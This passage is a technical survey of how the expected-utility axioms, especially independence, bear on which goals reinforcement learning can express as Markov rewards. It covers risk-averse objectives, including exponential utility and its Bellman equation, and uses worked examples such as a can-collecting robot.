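# Risk-averse and multi-objective reinforcement learning and the independence axiom

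## Expected utility, the independence axiom and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. In the standard problem, the agent looks for the way of acting with the highest expected sum of rewards. This is a special case of maximising expected utility, an older rule from economics and philosophy. Under that rule, each possible outcome is assigned a number, and the best option is the one with the highest probability-weighted sum of these numbers. Many goals that a designer might have do not appear to fit this form. A designer may care more about the worst tenth of cases than about the average, or have several aims and no fixed rate for trading one against another. Whether such goals can be restated as expected reward depends on a few assumptions about preference, of which the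 independence axiom causes the most difficulty. Roughly, the axiom requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

In this theory, an agent ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A coin flip that gives an apple on heads and a banana on tails is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed apple, which has probability 1. For two lotteries $A$ and $B$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ is the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ with probability $1-p$. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that the agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$. If $B \succsim A$ also holds, the agent is indifferent, written $A \sim B$; otherwise, the preference for $A$ is strict.

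In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that four conditions on $\succsim$ are together equivalent to expected utility. The versions here follow *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which restates the conditions for reinforcement learning.

Completeness requires that for all $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana satisfies this condition, but someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder case, the choice between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. The axiom's plausibility depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since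 an agent who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and many of them think an agent can rationally withhold one. A common fallback is to require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other conditions.

Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. It is the least disputed of the four axioms, though it has critics. Suppose a buyer choosing among three cars compares one pair on speed because that is their most noticeable difference, another pair on safety and the last on looks. The buyer may then prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The philosopher John Broome replies that the value of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

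Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ at which $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$, so that the agent is indifferent between $B$ and a gamble between the better and worse options. Many people reject this when the worse option is death and the possible gain is small. They deny, for example, that any gamble on their life could be worth ten dollars. The encyclopedia notes that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

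Independence: for all $A$, $B$ and $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with a choice of snacks. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is offered a choice of two coins with the same probability of heads. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails; the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to prefer the first coin however the coins are weighted, even if heads comes up only one time in a thousand. Both coins give chocolate on tails, so the chocolate cannot affect the choice. It is also irrelevant whether bananas go well with chocolate, because no flip gives both.

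Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives the usual defence of the axiom. If you have to say before the flip which fruit you want on heads, your answer makes no difference when the coin lands tails. When it lands heads, you face a plain choice between apple and banana, and it seems only rational to choose as you would have done without a coin. Machina calls this argument prescriptive because it concerns how people ought to choose. People often choose otherwise, most famously in a pair of problems that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Defenders and critics of the axiom disagree about whether the value of what happens on heads may depend on what would have happened on tails. Defenders say the tails branch is irrelevant once heads has come up. Critics reply that someone who has just missed a fortune may reasonably feel differently about bearing further risk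 from someone who has just escaped a disaster.

### From the axioms to a utility function

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem runs as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, giving each outcome a real number, such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher value of

$$u(P) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i),$$

where $P$ gives outcome $x_i$ the probability $p_i$. The theorem makes no claim that anyone carries out this calculation, only that an agent who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries as if by it.

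A holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how outcomes are assigned utilities. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Let $u = 1$ for Cardiff and $u = 0$ for Amsterdam. By continuity, the traveller finds some gamble between those two cities exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble offers Cardiff with probability 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

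Now take a ticket that gives Amsterdam with probability 0.2, Bangkok with 0.4 and Cardiff with 0.4. Bangkok and its equivalent gamble are equally good, so by independence, replacing Bangkok with that gamble inside the ticket makes the ticket neither better nor worse. Only Amsterdam and Cardiff then remain, and the chance of Cardiff is $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.7$. This equals the expected utility of the original ticket, $0.2 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 1$. Any ticket over the three cities can be reduced in this way to a single chance of Cardiff. The traveller wants that chance to be as high as possible, and can therefore compare any two tickets by comparing two numbers. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the comparisons form one consistent ranking.

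The utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the cities 1, 4 and 5, and the ranking of tickets stays the same. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ranking. For example, a 50-50 gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and overtakes the first. The order of the outcomes is therefore not enough to rank gambles. The break-even gambles also show the distances between outcomes, such as that Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

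### Straight, parallel indifference lines

Economists call expected utility linear in the probabilities because the formula for $u(P)$ multiplies each probability by a constant and adds up the results. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat assumed that a money gamble is worth its average payoff, a rule that is linear in both the probabilities and the payoffs. Expected utility is also linear in the probabilities, but it need not be linear in the payoffs, since $u$ can curve in any way with money. For the traveller, moving one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Bangkok adds 0.0075 of utility, whether the chance of Bangkok was zero or 90 per cent beforehand.

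When there are three outcomes, the property can be shown in a diagram, which Machina uses throughout. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, $p_1$, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best, $p_3$. The middle outcome has the remaining probability, so every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners each give one outcome for certain. Indifference curves connect the lotteries that the agent finds equally good.

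Independence fixes the shape of that map, in two steps. Suppose $A \sim B$. Mixing both with $B$ gives $pA + (1-p)B \sim pB + (1-p)B$, and the right-hand side is just $B$. So every point on the segment between $A$ and $B$ is as good as its ends, and the indifference curves are straight. Next mix $A$ and $B$ with any third lottery $C$. Independence makes the two mixtures equally good, and the segment that joins them runs parallel to the segment from $A$ to $B$, only shorter, because the shared part $(1-p)C$ shifts both ends by the same amount. The lines are therefore parallel too. Their slope is

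$$\frac{u(x_2) - u(x_1)}{u(x_3) - u(x_2)},$$

which for the traveller comes to 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. The line that starts at the corner for certain Bangkok climbs at that slope and meets the opposite edge of the triangle at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the break-even gamble again. One measured slope thus settles the agent's preferences over the whole triangle.

Conversely, if preferences follow a linear $u$, independence holds. The utility of $pA + (1-p)C$ minus that of $pB + (1-p)C$ equals $p\,(u(A) - u(B))$, because the terms in $C$ cancel. This gives a practical test: if a proposed objective's indifference curves bend or fan out anywhere in the triangle, it is not an expected utility.

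### Lotteries whose prizes are lotteries

Replacing the traveller's Bangkok with a gamble turned the ticket into a two-stage lottery, in which the first draw picks a city or a second ticket and the second draw settles that second ticket. The calculation implicitly assumed that a lottery over lotteries is worth exactly as much as the single-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Decision theorists call this assumption the reduction of compound lotteries. For example, suppose a fair coin pays chocolate on tails and, on heads, leads to a second fair coin toss between an apple and a banana. Under this assumption, the gamble is worth the same as a single draw with a quarter chance of an apple, a quarter chance of a banana and a half chance of chocolate.

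The Stanford Encyclopedia lists reduction as a separate technical assumption behind the theorem. Bowling and colleagues don't need to list it because they define a mixture as a single distribution, with no separate stages. Either way, the assumption rules out some preferences. An agent that enjoys suspense, or that minds taking two risks in a row more than one risk of the same overall size, cares about the stages, which reduction ignores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their framework could not account for a specific pleasure in gambling.

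The reduction assumption matters for an agent that acts over many steps, because chance enters at every step. If the outcome is only the total score at the end, reduction discards information about when the agent learned something. If the outcome is instead the full ordered record of the agent's observations and actions, that timing is part of the outcome, and a utility function can reward or penalise it.

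### Agents, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. "Markov" refers to the fact that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must carry everything about the past that bears on the future. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time onwards,

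$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots,$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that may shrink later rewards. The value of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state on.

Because the return equals the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\bigr).$$

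For the best policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\bigr).$$

This lets a program work backwards from the end, which is called dynamic programming. Suppose a robot that collects empty cans has two steps left and a low battery. Rewards are not discounted, and each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, which gives a reward of −3. Searching on a low battery finds a can with probability 0.9 and leaves the battery low; otherwise the battery dies. Searching on a full battery always finds a can, and the battery never dies. Going home to recharge takes one step and gives no reward.

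With one step left, a full battery is worth 1, and a low one is worth $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ if the robot searches. With two steps left and a low battery, searching is worth $0.9 \times (1 + 0.6) + 0.1 \times (-3 + 1) = 1.24$ and recharging is worth $0 + 1 = 1$, so the robot should search.

The same problem can also be described in terms of lotteries. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions. A policy and the environment together give each history a probability, the product of the probabilities of each observation and action along the way, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over histories. Searching twice produces a total of 2 with probability 0.81 and a total of −2 with probability 0.19. Two different histories lead to the total of −2, depending on when the battery dies. Recharging first produces a total of 1 for certain.

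Bowling and colleagues build their account of goals on this. They define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries on histories, and one policy beats another when, from some history length onwards, the agent prefers the lottery it produces. The definition does not mention the environment, which only limits the lotteries on offer. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists this separation as an advantage of expected utility for specifying rewards, particularly where the environment is complex or unknown. It also credits expected utility with reliably ranking both mediocre policies and the best ones. Bowling and colleagues' account excludes some apparent goals. In an example they take from earlier work, a designer accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same lottery, so the account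 allows no preference between them and no reward can distinguish them.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single received number, the reward. This is a stronger claim than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which gives each whole history a utility but leaves open whether that utility is a sum of step-by-step rewards. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and later Bowling and colleagues had to add an axiom about time.

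*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single reward of this step-by-step kind can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the hypothesis anyway can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable and measurable on one scale. The theorem helps identify why a goal cannot be expressed. As *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, preferences over lotteries that no utility function represents must violate at least one of the four axioms. If a utility function exists but suitable rewards do not, the preferences violate the further axiom. If a designer distinguishes between policies that produce the same lottery, the goal is not a ranking of lotteries.

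When a goal does not fit expected reward, watching what an agent chooses is not enough to identify which assumption the goal violates. The can-collecting robot's owner might prefer the certain single can to the gamble with the higher average. That preference is compatible with all four axioms. If a total of −2 has utility 0 and a total of 2 has utility 1, any utility above 0.81 for a total of 1 produces it. A second owner might make the same choice by looking only at the average of the worst tenth of cases, a rule that violates independence when applied to every choice.

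## What turns an expected utility into a sum of rewards

The preferences of the can-collecting robot's first owner fit a utility over whole histories, but this does not yet give the robot a reward for each step that sums to that utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem treats every history as a separate outcome, so it does not constrain how the utility of a long history relates to the utilities of its parts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate this with an agent that takes one of two routes to the same place and then chooses between two final destinations. The four axioms allow the agent to prefer one destination after the first route and the other after the second, even though the destinations are the same in both cases.

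There is always a way to turn such a utility into rewards. Let $h$ be the history so far, $t$ the next step (one observation and one action) and $h \cdot t$ the history with that step added. Then pay the agent

$$r(h, t) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The intermediate terms cancel along any history, so if the empty history has utility 0, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Suppose an owner values $n$ cans at $\sqrt{n}$. The first can earns a reward of 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, which sum to $\sqrt{3}$. The robot does the same thing each time but gets a different reward, so whoever assigns the rewards must count the cans. For an arbitrary utility, they must remember the entire history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that rewards that depend on the entire history are a reasonable target for learning, because the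 number of possible histories grows so fast with their length. Standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, $r(t)$, which depends only on the latest step.

### Temporal indifference

Bowling and colleagues identify the missing condition, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It is easiest to see without discounting. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery in which step $t$ happens first and lottery $A$ follows. The axiom then requires, for every step $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

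$$\tfrac{1}{2}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{1}{2}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{2}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{1}{2}A.$$

Each side is a fair coin flip between $A$ and $B$, with $t$ added before $A$ on one side and before $B$ on the other. An agent that is always indifferent between the two sides gives $t$ the same worth whatever comes after it.

The owner with the square-root utility prefers the right side. Let $t$ be finding one can, $A$ finding three cans and $B$ finding none. The left side gives four cans or nothing, with an average utility of 1. The right side gives one can or three, with an average utility of about 1.37. An owner who values each can equally is indifferent, because the average is 2 on both sides.

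With discounting, each step has its own number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the axiom becomes

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A, \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

The coin is now biased towards the branch that contains $t$, to make up for the lower weight of whatever follows $t$. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1/2, for example, that branch has probability 2/3 and the other has 1/3. No single value of $\gamma(t)$ works for the square-root owner, because putting one can in front of three would need a multiplier of 0.58 and putting it in front of eight would need 0.71.

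Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the four original axioms and temporal $\gamma$-indifference if and only if expected utility represents them, with $u = 0$ for the empty history and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$. The derivation of this formula is short. Let $A$ be the history $h$ and let $B$ be the empty history. By the first four axioms, the utility of each side of the indifference is an average. Multiplying both averages by $1 + \gamma(t)$ leaves $u(t \cdot h) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, and $u(t)$ is the reward. The theorem also has a formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in the same language.

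If a designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms, the designer can recover the reward and discount by comparing very short histories. The utility of a single step $t$ is its reward $r(t)$, and the utility of taking the same step twice is $r(t)(1 + \gamma(t))$. Dividing the second by the first and subtracting 1 gives the discount $\gamma(t)$, provided the reward is not zero. Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that measures each utility by looking for break-even gambles, as in the example of the traveller and Bangkok.

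### Memorylessness, additivity and discounting

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach nearly the same formula from an axiom that is easier to read. Memorylessness requires that

$$t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A \succsim B,$$

so that an agent comparing two futures from its current state can ignore how it got there.

The proof depends on independence. Before step $t$ the agent ranks futures by $u(A)$, and after it by $u(t \cdot A)$. Memorylessness makes these rankings the same, and both measures are expected utilities. Two expected utilities that rank every lottery alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, so $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + m(t)u(A)$. Here $r(t)$ shifts the zero and is the reward, while $m(t)$ changes the unit and is a positive multiplier on everything later. Without independence, two measures that give the same ranking could be related by any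 increasing function, and the formula would not follow.

The multiplier can be greater than 1. Suppose the robot can pass through a gate after which every can counts double. Doubling does not change which future is best, so memorylessness holds. But the total is no longer a plain sum of rewards, for which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. For earlier histories $g$ and $g'$ that end in the same state, futures $A$ and $B$ from that state, and any other lotteries $C$ and $D$, additivity requires

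$$(1-p)\,C + p\,(g \cdot A) \;\succsim\; (1-p)\,D + p\,(g \cdot B)$$

to hold exactly when it holds with $g'$ in place of $g$. The agent must be able to swap the past in one branch of each gamble, even if the other branches differ.

The gate breaks this. Suppose one gamble is a coin flip between "the gate, then two cans" and nothing, and another is a coin flip between "the gate, then no cans" and three cans without the gate. The first is worth 2 on average and the second 1.5. If the gate is removed from both gambles, the first falls to 1 and the second stays at 1.5, so the preference reverses.

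Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, their temporal $\gamma$-indifference axiom is equivalent to additivity if $\gamma(t) = 1$ everywhere, and to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can be any positive number. Their main theorem allows discounts that vary from step to step but never exceed 1, so it lies between these two cases. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also have a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, which suits games such as chess, where only the final position counts. Under this axiom, utility is the difference between a number for the last state and a number for the first.

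In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks whether rational preferences require the same discount at every step. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. With a fixed discount of 0.9 and one state per path, rewards chosen to match the utilities of the high path and the four jumping routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their original order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1, although the original utilities don't look irrational.

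Pitis applies the four axioms to lotteries over pairs of a state and a policy and adds three more. One of these, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank its later plans the same way just before and just after it acts. Together, the axioms yield a recursion with a reward and a multiplier for each state and action, and the cliff utilities fit it. Earlier economists had argued that a multiplier above 1 is impossible, because repeating the step forever would make utility grow without bound. Pitis replies that some endless repetitions cannot happen, so an agent need not value them. In chess, for example, White cannot play the same pawn move forever. The last of Pitis's axioms still requires discounting in the long run.

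Pitis also proves that a fixed discount is enough if only the best policy matters. For any discount below 1, some reward makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the right value, but it may reverse the ranking of worse policies. How much this matters depends on how close the agent gets to the optimum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a ranking of all policies because learning algorithms rarely find the best one in complex environments. If a task were just a desired mapping from states to actions, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for deviating would always be enough.

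### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues start from tasks and look for rewards that express them. A task may be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make the four policies that do this better than all the rest.

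In the "steady state" case described earlier, one of Abel and colleagues' two smallest counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state neither reaches. According to Bowling and colleagues, the case violates none of the five axioms, but it does violate the assumption that agents compare policies by the lotteries over histories they produce. Pitis excludes the same case with an axiom about unrealisable actions. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the assumption about lotteries lets the preference between two policies' outcomes go back and forth for a long time, as long as it eventually settles. They expect there to be many other ways of connecting policies to outcomes.

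In the "entailment" case, the agent acts once in each of two states and has the same two actions in both. The acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both policies optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are also optimal.

Here the preferences violate temporal indifference. Let $A$ be taking the second action in the second state and $B$ taking the first action there. The theorem's formula gives

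$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A) - u(B)\bigr).$$

If the agent began with the first action, the left side must be positive, so $A$ must have a higher utility than $B$. If it began with the second action, the left side must be negative, so $B$ must have the higher utility. No discount satisfies both requirements. The task is still compatible with independence, because all four original axioms hold if histories get utility 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match, and lotteries are ranked by their average utility.

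Such tasks turned up when Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that made all the accepted policies optimal. Sets were less likely to have such a reward when their policies were less alike. More sets could be expressed under a looser standard, which lets accepted policies differ in value as long as each beats every rejected one. For instance, if the only unacceptable policy in the entailment case is to take the second action twice, giving that action a lower reward is enough.

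For a known finite environment, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them.

### Failures of independence and failures of additivity

The square-root owner and the entailment task each have a utility over histories whose average ranks lotteries correctly. Neither can be expressed as a Markov reward, because the utility is not additive over time, even allowing for discounting: it does not split into a reward for each step plus a discounted remainder. The owner who looks only at the worst tenth of cases violates independence, so no utility over histories has an average that reproduces that owner's ranking. Independence also fails for constrained problems and for penalties on the variance of the return.

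Skalse and Abate group risk-averse tasks with others that a Markov reward cannot express, but their theorem about curved utilities concerns only additivity. They show that, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards put all infinite trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm or square root of another reward's return, although maximising the average of either is maximising an expected utility. They explain that whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. They note, however, that any transformation of the return is possible if the environment branches like a tree. Only one route then leads to each state, so the state already contains the history.

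Adding memory to the state therefore restores additivity. In the entailment case, adding the agent's first action is enough, because the rewards in the second state can then depend on that action. For the square-root owner, the state must include the total reward collected so far. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the least memory that a given set of preferences requires. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same state, the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any shared next step. For the square-root owner, histories with equal numbers of cans meet these conditions. Haskell's method does not assume expected utility, but it requires the agent to agree with its later self about which plan is best.

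Adding memory to the state does not let a reward represent a goal that violates independence. However much of the past the enlarged state records, the reward still gives each full history a total, and ranking lotteries by their expected total satisfies independence. Such a reward may yield the same best policy as the original goal in a particular environment, but it cannot reproduce the goal's ranking of all lotteries.

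## Risk aversion that keeps the independence axiom

The owner who values $n$ cans at $\sqrt{n}$ is cautious about gambles but still satisfies independence, because he or she ranks lotteries by the average of $\sqrt{n}$. Economists usually model risk aversion this way, applying a concave function, whose slope falls as its input grows, to an amount of money and then taking the expectation. In reinforcement learning, the return takes the place of money.

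### Curved utility and the certainty equivalent

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, introduce risk aversion with a choice between 50 for certain and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. Both options average 50, but most people take the certain 50, as does anyone with a strictly concave utility $u$. The certainty equivalent measures how cautious they are. It is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble $X$:

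$$\mathrm{CE}(X) = u^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\bigr).$$

With a square-root utility, the 5% chance of 1,000 has an expected utility of $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} = 1.58$, so it is worth only $1.58^2 = 2.50$ for certain. The risk premium is the difference between the mean and this amount, 47.50. Because $u^{-1}$ is an increasing function, certainty equivalents rank lotteries in the same order as expected utility, so this ranking satisfies independence.

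How cautious an agent is may depend on how much it already has. The Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion at wealth $x$ is

$$A(x) = -\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)}.$$

The second derivative measures how sharply the utility function curves, and dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility. For a small gamble, the risk premium is roughly half of $A(x)$ times the variance, where $x$ is the average final wealth.

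Skalse and Abate list three standard families of risk-averse utility, and $A(x)$ behaves differently in each. Isoelastic utilities, which include the logarithm and powers of $x$ such as the square root, have $A(x) = \alpha/x$ for some constant $\alpha$, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer. Quadratic utility, $x - \alpha x^2$, makes the agent more risk-averse as it gets richer, and beyond $x = 1/(2\alpha)$ more wealth lowers utility. Exponential utility, $-e^{-\alpha x}$, has $A(x) = \alpha$ at every level of wealth.

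An agent with a square-root utility that has earned nothing so far values a fair coin flip paying 0 or 2 at $(\sqrt{2}/2)^2 = 0.5$. If the agent has already earned 10, the flip leads to 10 or 12, which is as good as 10.98 for certain, so the flip is worth about 0.98. If the agent can choose between the flip and a sure 0.8, it takes the 0.8 when it has earned nothing and the flip when it has earned 10. Its best action therefore depends on the running total, the reward it has collected so far.

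### Risk in reward and risk in utility

Skalse and Abate also compare a 50 per cent chance of \$2,000,000 with a certain \$900,000. Most people prefer the certain sum, although the gamble pays more on average. One reason is that they value \$2,000,000 more than \$900,000, but less than twice as much. A concave utility function expresses this, and the certain sum then has the higher average utility.

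Someone might reply that they have already allowed for how much good the money would do them, and they still want to avoid the gamble. Expected utility permits this if they measure that good on a scale separate from their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, such as a score for health or life satisfaction. Their utility is then a concave function of that score.

If they measure utility by their own break-even gambles, as in the example of the traveller and Bangkok, their utilities already reflect all their risk aversion. On that scale, an outcome has utility 1/2 because it is as good as a coin flip between outcomes with utilities 0 and 1, so an agent cannot also prefer the sure outcome to the coin flip. Applying a second concave function to each outcome's utility only produces a different utility function, with different break-even gambles. To be averse to risk in utility itself, an agent must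 let the weight of one outcome depend on the other outcomes in the lottery. The owner who looks only at the worst tenth of cases does this, so that owner's preferences violate independence.

A reward in reinforcement learning is more like money than utility. A designer can assign a reward of 1 per can without implying that two cans are twice as good as one, as long as the agent maximises the average of a curved function of the return.

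### Exponential utility and its Bellman equation

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents whose caution does not depend on what they have. They assumed that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, its certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. Howard and Matheson called this the delta property, and only linear and exponential utilities have it. For an exponential utility, the certainty equivalent is

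$$V_k(X) = \frac{1}{k}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{kX}\bigr],$$

where the logarithm is natural. A negative $k$ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. As $k$ approaches 0, the value approaches the mean. (Some authors use the opposite sign for $k$.) With $k = -1$, the coin that pays 0 or 2 is worth $-\log\bigl((1 + e^{-2})/2\bigr)$, or about 0.57. To an agent that has already earned 10, it is still worth 0.57, because the factor $e^{-10}$ comes out of the expectation and the logarithm turns it back into 10.

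The same factoring gives a recursion. If $r$ is the next reward and $G'$ the undiscounted return after it, then $e^{k(r+G')} = e^{kr}e^{kG'}$, so the agent can evaluate the future without knowing the past. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \frac{1}{k}\log \sum_{s',r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\, e^{k(r + V(s'))}.$$

Consider the can-collecting robot again, with two steps left and a low battery. With $k = -0.2$, searching on the last step with a low battery is worth 0.42, down from 0.6 for a risk-neutral robot. Searching now is worth

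$$-5\log\bigl(0.9\,e^{-0.2 \times 1.42} + 0.1\,e^{-0.2 \times (-2)}\bigr) = 0.95,$$

which is less than the certain 1 from recharging, so the robot recharges. With $k = -0.1$, searching is worth 1.11 and the robot searches. The switch comes at about $k = -0.17$. In all these cases the robot needs to know only its battery level and the number of steps left.

For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson gave a procedure that finds the fixed policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step. The certainty equivalent per step under a given policy is $(1/k)\log\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $p_{ij}e^{kr_{ij}}$. Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the reward for that move. If every step is a new flip of the coin that pays 0 or 2, the certainty equivalent is again 0.57 per step.

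When the return has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation of $e^{kX}$ is $e^{k\mu + k^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

$$V_k(X) = \mu + \frac{k}{2}\sigma^2.$$

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, mistakenly omit the factor of one half from this formula. For other distributions, the formula is an approximation for small $k$. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz both include the half in this approximation.

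The approximation is poor when the stakes are high. For the coin that pays 0 or 2, with $k = -1$, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.57. For a coin that pays 0 or 20, it gives −40 instead of 0.69, although the worst possible result is 0. A coin flip between nothing and a prize is never worth more than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to this agent, however large the prize.

### A worst case over nearby models

Exponential utility also describes an agent that does not fully trust its model of the world. For negative $k$,

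$$V_k(X) = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \frac{1}{|k|}\, D(Q \,\|\, P) \right\},$$

where $P$ is the agent's model and $Q$ ranges over alternative distributions. The relative entropy $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, the average of $\log(Q/P)$ under $Q$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. One can imagine an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but must pay for each departure from the model. A more negative $k$ makes departures cheaper, so the agent prepares for worse models.

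The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome $x$ by $e^{kx}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the coin that pays 0 or 2, with $k = -1$, this raises the chance of 0 from 50 to 88 per cent. The average payoff falls to 0.24 and the penalty is 0.33, which add up to 0.57, as before. In a sequential problem, the opponent moves at every step. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* rewrite the recursion for average costs with a relative-entropy term and identify the result as the equation of a dynamic game.

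Choices alone may not show whether an agent dislikes risk or distrusts its model. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe Luo and Young's model of household saving, in which data on consumption and savings cannot distinguish between the two explanations. This worst-case rule satisfies independence, which such rules often violate, because its minimum is an increasing function of the average of $-e^{kX}$.

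### Discounting and the cost of learning

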